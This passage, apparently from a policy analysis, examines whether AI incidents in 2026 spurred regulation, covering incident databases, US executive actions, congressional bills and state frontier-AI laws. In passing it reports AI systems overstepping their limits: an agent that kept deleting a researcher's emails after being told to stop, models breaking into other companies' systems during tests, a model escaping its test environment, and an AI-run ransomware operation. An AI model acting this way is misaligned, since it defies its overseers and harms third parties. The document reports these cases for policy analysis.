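| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or delusions | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Policing, military and other institutional decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

About half the entries fall into the four groups made up mainly of faked images, voices and video. Some of the others are extremely serious, including a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which reports implicated a targeting system that purportedly used AI. But very few entries resemble the dangers that lead people to call for limits on frontier models, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes human control. The closest include a ransomware operation run by a language model and an AI agent that reportedly kept trying to delete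 a Meta safety researcher's emails after she told it to stop. The batch ends just before several late-July incidents involving AI agents.

We can't conclude from this that catastrophes are unlikely, because few smaller incidents of the same kind may precede a catastrophe. The OECD's September entries do include Anthropic's report that it had blocked attempts to use its models for biological weapons. The public learns of such attempts only if a company looks for misuse and discloses it.

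The databases count discrete incidents, so their rising totals are just as poor a guide to harms that accumulate gradually. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page, which describes a system for rating the severity of entries in the AI Incident Database, warns that rating incidents one at a time misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children from all three records, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot, or subtle persuasion by one, rarely produces an event that anyone can report.

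A change in the kind of incident can be more informative than a change in the number. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a catalogue of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did, lists 27 attacks in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. This growth could reflect wider use of AI and closer attention to such attacks. The share of attacks in which AI did some of the hacking itself, rather than just assisting a person, also rose, from none in 2024 to 16 per cent in 2025 and 45 per cent in 2026. Wider use would not by itself change that share. The simplest explanation is that AI became better at hacking, though reporters might have become keener to write about autonomous attacks.

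### Whether repetition builds pressure or dulls it

A flawed count could still affect policy if people respond to it, or to the stream of stories behind it. But *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* argues that disasters now hold the public's attention less well because of the flood of information during COVID-19, along with misinformation and political polarisation. The study used Google Trends to track public interest in 18 hurricanes for a year each: six before the pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower for the hurricanes during and after the pandemic than for those before it.

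This is thin evidence that repeated AI incidents will dull the public's reaction. Six hurricanes per period is very few, and storms differ a lot in strength and damage. People may also have started looking for news outside Google. Most importantly, the study compares periods and doesn't test whether one hurricane reduces interest in the next. It also measures what the public searched for, not what legislators did. Alexandrova's finding that European leaders gave each event less attention in busier years is more relevant, though it doesn't concern AI either.

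Other research suggests that repetition can help an event get coverage. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes a study of why some events dominate the news for a week or more while similar ones don't. Two of the factors were similar items in recent news, which gave journalists a ready way to frame the new event, and space on the news agenda. A run of AI incidents could therefore make the next one easier to understand but leave less room to report it. The OECD says AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so they may also be competing with a growing number of other stories about AI.

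In San Francisco, one injury and a robotaxi company's handling of it led regulators to act after dozens of earlier incidents had not. By August 2023, the city's fire department had logged more than 50 occasions that year on which robotaxis got in its crews' way, but California's utilities commission still voted to let the robotaxi companies expand. In October, a robotaxi belonging to one of them, Cruise, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits that month, also accusing the company of misrepresenting its cars' safety.

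A pattern of crashes led Tesla to recall cars with its Autopilot system, because investigators use patterns to tell a defect from bad luck. In August 2021, the federal road safety regulator began investigating Autopilot after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles were present. It went on to review 956 crashes, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to update their software. The regulator soon began to question whether the update had worked.

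The main difference is probably that the federal regulator had the job of looking for patterns and the power to act on them, while nobody has that job for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues note that after a self-driving Uber killed a woman in 2018, regulators had a company to deal with, whereas people had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any authority took an interest. Hundreds of deepfake incidents could therefore lead to less action than one fatal crash, even if the public were equally worried about both.

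### Totals and named victims

Legislators often argue for an AI bill by talking about a particular victim. Senator Ted Cruz promoted the Take It Down Act with the story of a Texas teenager whose classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. Gluck and Fryc likewise found high-profile incidents behind many chatbot bills.

Legislators sometimes cite totals. Senator Dick Durbin argued for a 2023 bill on child sexual abuse material partly by pointing to the rise in reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. American law requires online platforms to report such material to the center when they find it, so that total has an official standing that a count of news stories lacks. It can still rise because of wider use or better detection.

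Totals can also reach politicians through the press. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, a *Guardian* headline said that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The OECD says it built its monitor partly to inform policymakers, who may use it in briefings the public never sees.

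Researchers could measure how much incident totals matter by searching hearings and floor speeches, as DeLeo and colleagues did for diseases, and comparing how often legislators cite a total with how often they name a single case. If bills advanced after named cases but not after new totals, the pressure behind them would come from particular incidents, even as the total rose.

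## What governments did after the AI shocks of 2026

A single named case may do more to help a bill pass than a rising count of incidents, and several such cases occurred within seven months in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. In September, a researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken actions it had not intended.

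The US government responded to all four shocks, sometimes within days. But by 6 December 2026 Congress had passed no binding law on the safety of frontier models, and the White House had relied mostly on voluntary cooperation from companies.

These episodes are the best direct test so far of whether warning shots prompt governments to act, because they concern AI rather than oil or medicines. The test is mild, though, because nobody reported any deaths and each episode became public through disclosure by a company or an employee. People who expect governments to act only after an AI disaster can fairly reply that none of these episodes was a disaster.

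### Mythos and the voluntary order of June

Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies. It said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Although the announcement was about the model's abilities rather than an attack, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

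Mythos also led the White House to reconsider its AI policy. President Trump had repealed many of the previous administration's AI rules within hours of returning to office in January 2025, but by May 2026 his advisers were considering stricter ones. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that companies might release future models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

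Some of these ideas were older than Mythos. Officials had been working on a plan for the Pentagon to test the AI models that governments use, and one source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* said this work began before Mythos was announced. President Biden's order, which Trump revoked, had already required companies to submit the results of their safety tests. Mythos therefore probably did more to revive and speed up existing proposals than to inspire new ones.

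Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a revised version without a ceremony. A leaked draft of the first version would have given the government 90 days' early access to the most powerful models, while the final order allows up to 30 days.

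Early access was voluntary in both versions, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Some people involved had wanted it to be compulsory. A source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* said that David Sacks, a former White House AI chief who still advises Trump, secured both the voluntary framework and the shorter period.

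The order places its firmest duties on government agencies, which must strengthen their own cyber defences. It also sets up a clearinghouse where officials and volunteers from industry will find and fix software flaws. Nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing of AI models, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* stresses. Congress could still create a licensing system.

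CSIS judged that Mythos had done very little to change the administration's approach. Most of the major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. The order also fits the worry that officials address only the part of an AI danger they already recognise. They responded to a model that could hack by improving network security, not by limiting the development of such models.

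### A binding restriction that lasted weeks

The think tank's verdict soon looked incomplete, because less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the controls later in June.

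This was the most forceful federal action in any of these episodes, and it required no new law. It followed a technical report rather than a public scare, so it isn't evidence that governments act once voters are frightened.

Politics may have contributed too. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. On the day Trump signed the June order, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government could "weaponize" the order against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called the restriction on Fable 5 chaotic and listed susceptibility to outside interests among the reasons to distrust the administration's oversight of AI.

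OpenAI also delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). The request was not a binding rule, but the practice seems to have continued. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a new bill to license frontier models would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

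If so, the United States had acquired an informal licensing system under an order that said it did not create one. Birkland found that American disaster laws often changed while officials' behaviour stayed much the same, but here officials changed their behaviour before the law changed. The arrangement is weak because officials can end it without passing a law, and companies can't easily tell in advance what will satisfy those officials.

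### The break-in and the kill switch

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. They may have been able to move so quickly because their bill leaves some of the hardest questions to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would determine the companies, models and incidents the law covers.

There were other incidents of this kind that month. The day before it admitted the breach, OpenAI described a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment, according to Axios. Around the end of July, Anthropic admitted that some of its models had broken into three customers' systems during tests, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

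On 30 July, the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar said she and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess, according to *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026). She spoke nine days after OpenAI's admission, at a hearing partly about AI threats to communication networks. The breach may have encouraged her, but she and Thune had already worked on a similar bill in the previous Congress.

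Congress passed neither proposal before the recess. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a kill switch for models that "go rogue". His wording suggests that he drew at least his description of the problem from the July incidents.

### A resignation that moved Congress more than a break-in

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic, giving up his shares in the company to speak out. He had trained models for about three years, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. His posts drew about 100 million views. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

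Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to Solender. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

Coxon's resignation reportedly did more for that bill than the July break-in had. It seems to have made an existing bill more urgent, much as the Exxon Valdez spill did for oil-spill liability. Klobuchar had promised the bill with Thune almost six weeks before Coxon resigned. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) therefore gives his letter too much credit for bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate together on one bill, which it says a decade of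 hearings and forums had failed to do.

It is odd that a resignation had more effect than an actual break-in. One possible explanation is timing. OpenAI's admission came shortly before the August recess, whereas Coxon spoke when Congress was back in Washington and an election was eight weeks away.

Coxon's warning was also easier to interpret than the breach. A legislator who heard about the breach had to work out what it implied about more capable systems, and could reasonably treat it as a cybersecurity problem. Coxon said outright what he feared, and his colleagues confirmed that they feared it too. This fits Elmore's claim that people need an explanation before an event can move them. The warning also reached the public and Congress at the same time, a condition in Birkland's definition that AI incidents usually don't meet.

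A third explanation is that the earlier events had prepared Congress for Coxon's warning. Three other insiders, Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had spoken out before him, with less effect on Congress. By September, legislators had already heard about Mythos, the June controls and the July break-ins, so an extreme warning may have sounded less far-fetched.

Coxon's warning didn't persuade everyone. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. A milder warning might have persuaded this legislator but would probably have reached far fewer people.

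Some legislators used the resignation to talk about the break-ins. On 15 September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their 2025 bill for a federal programme to test advanced AI. In their letter, they argued that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). It is difficult to measure the influence of either event alone, because the resignation made the issue urgent while the break-ins provided evidence of the danger.

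### OpenAI's policy window

On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI published its statement that the policy window was open. The statement doesn't mention Coxon. OpenAI said action was needed because of the abilities of its new Astra model, early signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay by its chief scientist. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned.

The July break-in seems to have influenced one of OpenAI's proposals. The company wanted developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models had circumvented during testing. This would have applied to Hugging Face, which learned who was behind the intrusion only several days after disclosing it. The proposal fits the breach better than the Kill Switch Act does.

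OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane attributes the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. A company that expects rules has a reason to help write them, as DuPont had in 1986, and OpenAI wanted federal rules to cover only the few frontier laboratories. But DuPont's change of position still helped produce a treaty, and the support of a leading AI company at least made it harder to argue that the whole industry opposed regulation.

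### Why the Senate talks stalled

The strongest resistance came from President Trump, who on 14 September called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He was partly right, as the June export controls had shown, but using that power depends on the judgement of whoever is in office.

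Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. In the Senate, Thune doubted that his own bill would win much support, and John Barrasso, his deputy, didn't expect any AI bill to get a vote. Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

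Some Democrats were also unhappy with the options. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch law and opposed preempting state laws with a weak federal standard. The FRONTIER Act had the most Republican support of the comprehensive House bills, but many Democrats rejected it because it would have overridden state laws. A shock can get legislators to agree that they need to act without resolving their dispute over who should be in charge.

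Congress also had little time. On 11 September the House had four working days left before a recess that would last until after the election. By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled. On 9 October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, wrote that the Thune–Klobuchar bill was a long way from a deal and predicted that none of the proposals would pass that year.

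The AI measure with the best chance of passing before the election aimed to control the electricity costs of AI data centres. News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026) called it relatively toothless. Even during what Solender described as a panic, Congress came closer to acting on a harm that was reaching voters gradually through their electricity bills than on the break-ins or extinction.

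### The voluntary accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September, fifteen days after his "hoax" post. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agreement contained safety promises but no dates or penalties.

The president therefore responded to the September alarm, or at least to the pressure that followed it, while denying that there was any cause for alarm. The accord may also have made a law seem less urgent, as BP's $20 billion fund did after the Deepwater Horizon spill. But it can't be the main reason the Senate talks failed, because they were already in trouble.

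In early October, the White House announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It began work in mid-October with a 120-day time limit, which would expire around February 2027.

In response to Anthropic's disclosure that month, the new Force told laboratories to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Federal agencies also issued voluntary safety practices.

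In October, several senior Democrats on House committees asked Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had acted in ways its designers didn't intend. As members of the minority party, they couldn't compel the companies to answer.

### What changed after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, but the old Congress remained in office until January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported plans for independent testing of advanced models, clearer liability for the harm they cause, and protection from rising electricity costs. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the vote, evidently in part because some investors expected a stricter Congress, although doubts about the return on AI spending also contributed.

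From January, Democrats will be able to compel executives to testify, but their bills will still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats could also try to attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass each year.

Some Democrats and their allies are also preparing for another shock, which they expect will have to be worse than the events of the past eight months to prompt action. They told Claims Journal that control of the committees would help them build support for action if AI systems cause real-world harm. An analyst at an investment bank likewise thought a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

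On 20 November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly, and one senator proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Such a committee could prepare a law faster than several rival committees. It could also let other legislators avoid dealing with the problem themselves. The House Democrat who dismissed Coxon's warning liked the idea because the new panel could "do that work for me".

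A few days later, senior Democrats demanded new restrictions after Axios reported on safety fears inside the leading AI companies, as Mills wrote in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (2026). Like Coxon's resignation, this was a disclosure by insiders that led to calls for action within about a day.

The strongest proposals came in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing advanced models. A draft SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Trahan had also revised her FRONTIER Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

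The three bills were stricter than the June draft but not necessarily closer to passing. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes the June draft, which Obernolte, a Republican, had co-written and which already required independent audits and incident reporting. By 4 December he had not signed up to Trahan's new version, and Maloy was the only Republican behind any of the three bills. The bills are better evidence of what Democrats want than of what a divided government will agree to.

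The White House meanwhile made its voluntary approach more specific. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed that each company would hire an outside safety auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies still face no penalty for missing a deadline.

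The following day, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) presented AI regulation as a task for the Congress that meets in January. The article opens by describing models that solve complex problems, write their own code and carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. By then, people had begun to treat the individual incidents as part of a general picture of what AI had become.

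### Governments outside the United States

The shocks of 2026 involved American companies but also affected other countries. The June export controls targeted foreigners, so governments and businesses abroad learned that Washington could cut them off from a frontier model without warning. This gave them a reason to want both their own AI systems and safety rules.

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models. The date was therefore set two years before the Hugging Face breach, although enforcement began only weeks after it. Britain had also set up its system before these events. Its AI Security Institute was already testing frontier models by agreement with the companies, which were not legally required to take part.

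China matters most to American opponents of regulation. Arguing against American rules in his post of 14 September, Trump claimed that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. An Anthropic researcher quoted by Hashim and Irwin suggested that the Chinese leadership worries less about AI safety because it has stronger means of control. If this is right, an incident that alarms American legislators might not alarm Chinese officials, who may expect to be able to stop a similar system.

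Some companies also called for international action. On 23 September, the day Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled his bill to ban superintelligence, technology executives urged the United Nations to act, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). OpenAI had already called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. These appeals put international limits up for discussion but were not binding.

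### The American episodes compared

The table treats the June export controls as a separate episode, because they had their own trigger and were the only binding response.

| | Mythos | Fable 5 safeguards | Hugging Face breach | Coxon's resignation | Anthropic's October disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Announcement of a model with dangerous hacking ability, April | Report of a way around a model's safeguards, June | OpenAI's admission, 21 July | Public warning, 8 September | Unintended actions by Anthropic's models |
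| Lag | About two months | Unclear, but probably short | Two days to a bill, no law after four and a half months | Three weeks to an accord, no law after three months | Within the month |
| Instrument | Executive order | Export controls | Bill in the House | Voluntary accord, stalled Senate bill | Demand from the task force, voluntary practices |
| Binding on AI companies? | No | Yes | Only if the bill passes | No | No |
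| Did the proposal exist beforehand? | In part | The legal power did | Unclear | Yes, for the Senate bill | In part, since the June draft included incident reporting |
| Did it last? | Still in place, but voluntary | No, the government lifted it within weeks | Still in committee | First deadlines fall on 31 December | Too early to tell |

Matching each response to a single event oversimplifies the causes. The September accord, for instance, followed both the break-ins and the resignation, and the companies that signed it were already calling for common standards. The dates rule out later events as causes, but they aren't enough to determine how much each earlier event contributed.

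### How much credit the shocks deserve

The evidence that the shocks changed policy is strongest for the White House. The Trump administration took office promising to free AI from regulation, but about a month after the Mythos announcement it was discussing the approval of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described it as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful ones. The administration later restricted two models, persuaded OpenAI to delay a third, and obtained an accord. Gradual pressure alone probably wouldn't have changed its course so quickly, since public concern about AI was already widespread when Trump repealed the earlier rules.

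But most of these responses were easy to reverse. Apart from the brief export controls, the White House chose arrangements that companies could leave without penalty. The shocks changed how officials treated frontier models more than they changed what the law required of developers.

Members of Congress responded to the shocks by writing letters, founding a caucus for small AI businesses, and drafting increasingly detailed bills, but none of the safety bills passed. This counts against the idea that governments will act once they have a company to blame, because OpenAI admitted responsibility for the July breach within days.

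It is too early to call this a failure. Only four and a half months passed between OpenAI's admission and early December. Congress took 17 months to act after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though it had already debated the proposals for years. With the same delay, an AI law would pass in December 2027. Congress acted on thalidomide in under three months, but Kefauver's bill was already well advanced when the news broke, and none of the AI bills had got that far by July.

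A third reading is that the accumulation of events mattered more than any one of them. This explains why Coxon's warning had more effect than similar ones from better-known insiders, and why Hawley and Blumenthal wrote about "recent incidents" in the plural. It also fits the change in proposals, from a June draft that would have overridden state laws to December bills that wouldn't. No single event in between seems important enough to explain that change.

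There are two plausible alternatives to the pile-up reading. The first is that legislators were responding to AI systems becoming much more capable during the year, which they could have done even if no model had broken into anything. OpenAI gave growing capabilities as its reason for supporting stronger rules. The second is the election. Trahan dropped preemption only after it, when she needed fewer Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. A Democratic victory after a quieter summer might have produced a similar result.

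The pile-up still seems the best explanation of the proposals, because it can include the growth in capabilities. Each disclosure gave legislators a concrete example of what the new models could do and made later disclosures easier to believe. But more incidents won't necessarily force a law through. In the threshold model, the shocks raised the pressure, but the president's opposition kept the threshold high, and the election may have lowered it more than any incident did.

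Claims Journal describes voters turning against the rapid spread of data centres and their demand for power, so the election was not simply a verdict on the shocks. Two days after the vote, Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, named protecting consumers from the resulting energy costs as one of his priorities for 2027. If the new Congress does restrain the AI industry, it may start with energy costs, a harm that built up over years rather than from a single incident.

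## AI rules made without a single shock

While Congress debated frontier-model policy in 2026, other governments already had laws in place. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California and New York enacted frontier-model laws in 2025, and Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. All four laws came before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and none followed an AI disaster. They are therefore evidence against the claim that governments won't adopt serious rules without a shock, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much the laws require.

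| Law | Main duty | Dates and status in early December 2026 | Trigger its backers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks | Proposed 2021, in force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages | Trust in AI and a single European market |
| California SB 1047 | Test large models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down | Vetoed September 2024 | A possible future catastrophe |
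| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | An expert report and inaction by Congress |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Inaction by Congress |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027, audits from January 2028 | A mass shooting, an attack on a water utility, and Mythos |
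| California SB 813 | The state must designate expert bodies to assess AI, but developers can choose whether to use them | Signed September 2026, designations due by January 2028 | An expert panel's advice and that week's news |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state | Signed September 2026, registry due by January 2029 | A lack of standards for auditors |

### What ChatGPT changed in the EU's AI Act

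The AI Act began with a pledge Ursula von der Leyen made in 2019, before she became president of the European Commission, to propose AI legislation within her first hundred days. The Commission published a discussion paper in February 2020 and a full proposal in April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, set strict rules for high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, and left most others alone.

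A general-purpose model fits that scheme badly because its developer can't know what every customer will do with it. National governments had begun discussing this problem by late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The joint position they agreed on six days after the release already had a section on general-purpose AI but left most of the duties for later.

ChatGPT made it much harder to leave general-purpose models out of the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament added duties for their developers in June 2023. That autumn France, Germany and Italy argued that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The December 2023 compromise requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026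 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The release of ChatGPT was sudden and got enormous attention, but it was a product launch, not a disaster. The EU was already working on its AI Act, and ChatGPT changed what was in it, whereas the Exxon Valdez spill mainly affected when a law passed. Europe would probably have had some rules for general-purpose models anyway, but they might well have been vaguer.

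The act has been adopted, but its future is uncertain. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites Leicht's view that the act has faltered, that it has been repeatedly delayed, and that its enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

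Few other governments have gone as far. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. About four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Lindblom would have expected governments to extend existing institutions to AI in this way, but doing so has mostly produced rules for businesses that use AI, which those institutions already supervised.

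### How a vetoed Californian bill came back in pieces

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, was stricter than any of the state laws that followed it. It would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) recounts that he agreed California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill set standards by a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was being used in a high-risk setting.

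Newsom took smaller steps instead. On the day of the veto, he signed a bill requiring emergency officials to expand their work on AI threats to critical infrastructure (Governor of California, 2024). He also asked a panel of experts to advise on rules for frontier models. Exactly a year later, he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, citing the experts' report and the lack of a federal law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. It also protects whistleblowers and gives companies and the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state (Governor of California, 2025).

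California therefore got a binding law without a shock, but it was weaker than the bill the legislature had passed the year before. An earlier draft of SB 53 required a yearly independent audit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 813* (2026). Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened the law. A frightening incident in 2025 might have made their objections harder to accept.

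New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but after pressure from the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version on 19 December that required less of developers, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. Amendments in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law, but unlike that law, it still lets a new state office write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

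Illinois copied the same template and restored the yearly audit. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI to attack a water utility, and he alluded to Mythos (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Those events can't explain most of the law's content, because California had enacted nearly the same text before Anthropic announced Mythos. They may have helped add the audit requirement or win votes. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators opposed it. But OpenAI and Anthropic also supported it, which would have made it easier to vote for in any year.

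None of the three laws is very strict. In New York and Illinois, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even the higher fine is less than 0.6 per cent of such a developer's revenue. The laws mainly require the industry to disclose what it is doing rather than change what it sells, unlike the main rules on tobacco and lead.

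Although the laws developed gradually, they deal mainly with sudden harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that all three define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". Schwab and colleagues cite research that found no mechanism in SB 53 for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold.

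### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls this copying from state to state "reverse federalism". Large states pass matching laws until companies have to treat them as a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. This can work because a developer usually releases the same model everywhere. California, New York and Illinois have about 20 per cent of the American population, but legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the country's AI market.

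Lehane (2026) argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that matching state laws should have three parts: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. California supplied the first model, New York showed that another state could adopt it, and Illinois added the audits. Lehane warns states against "policy creep" beyond these parts and wants them to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

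Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* explains that the technology industry had spent nearly a year asking Congress to block state AI laws. When that effort stalled, Lehane set out to influence the state laws instead. He modelled the campaign on the industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists secured near-identical laws in many states while Congress never passed a national one. Privacy campaigners widely saw those laws as favouring the industry, partly because they stopped people from suing.

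Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but he was pleasantly surprised when the company endorsed the Illinois bill, which includes audits. Anthropic also supported the Illinois law. Pritzker backs matching state laws because he thinks Congress has failed to act. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

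Lehane also told Politico that he thought regulation was always going to happen in states like California, and that the only question was "what kind". He has an interest in presenting OpenAI as realistic rather than obstructive, but his account fits the gradual view well, since he describes a company that changed its strategy because of steady pressure in state legislatures.

The state laws could be temporary. OpenAI (2026) supports preemption of state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists. The three state laws already let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois will accept one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. A federal law could expressly override that condition.

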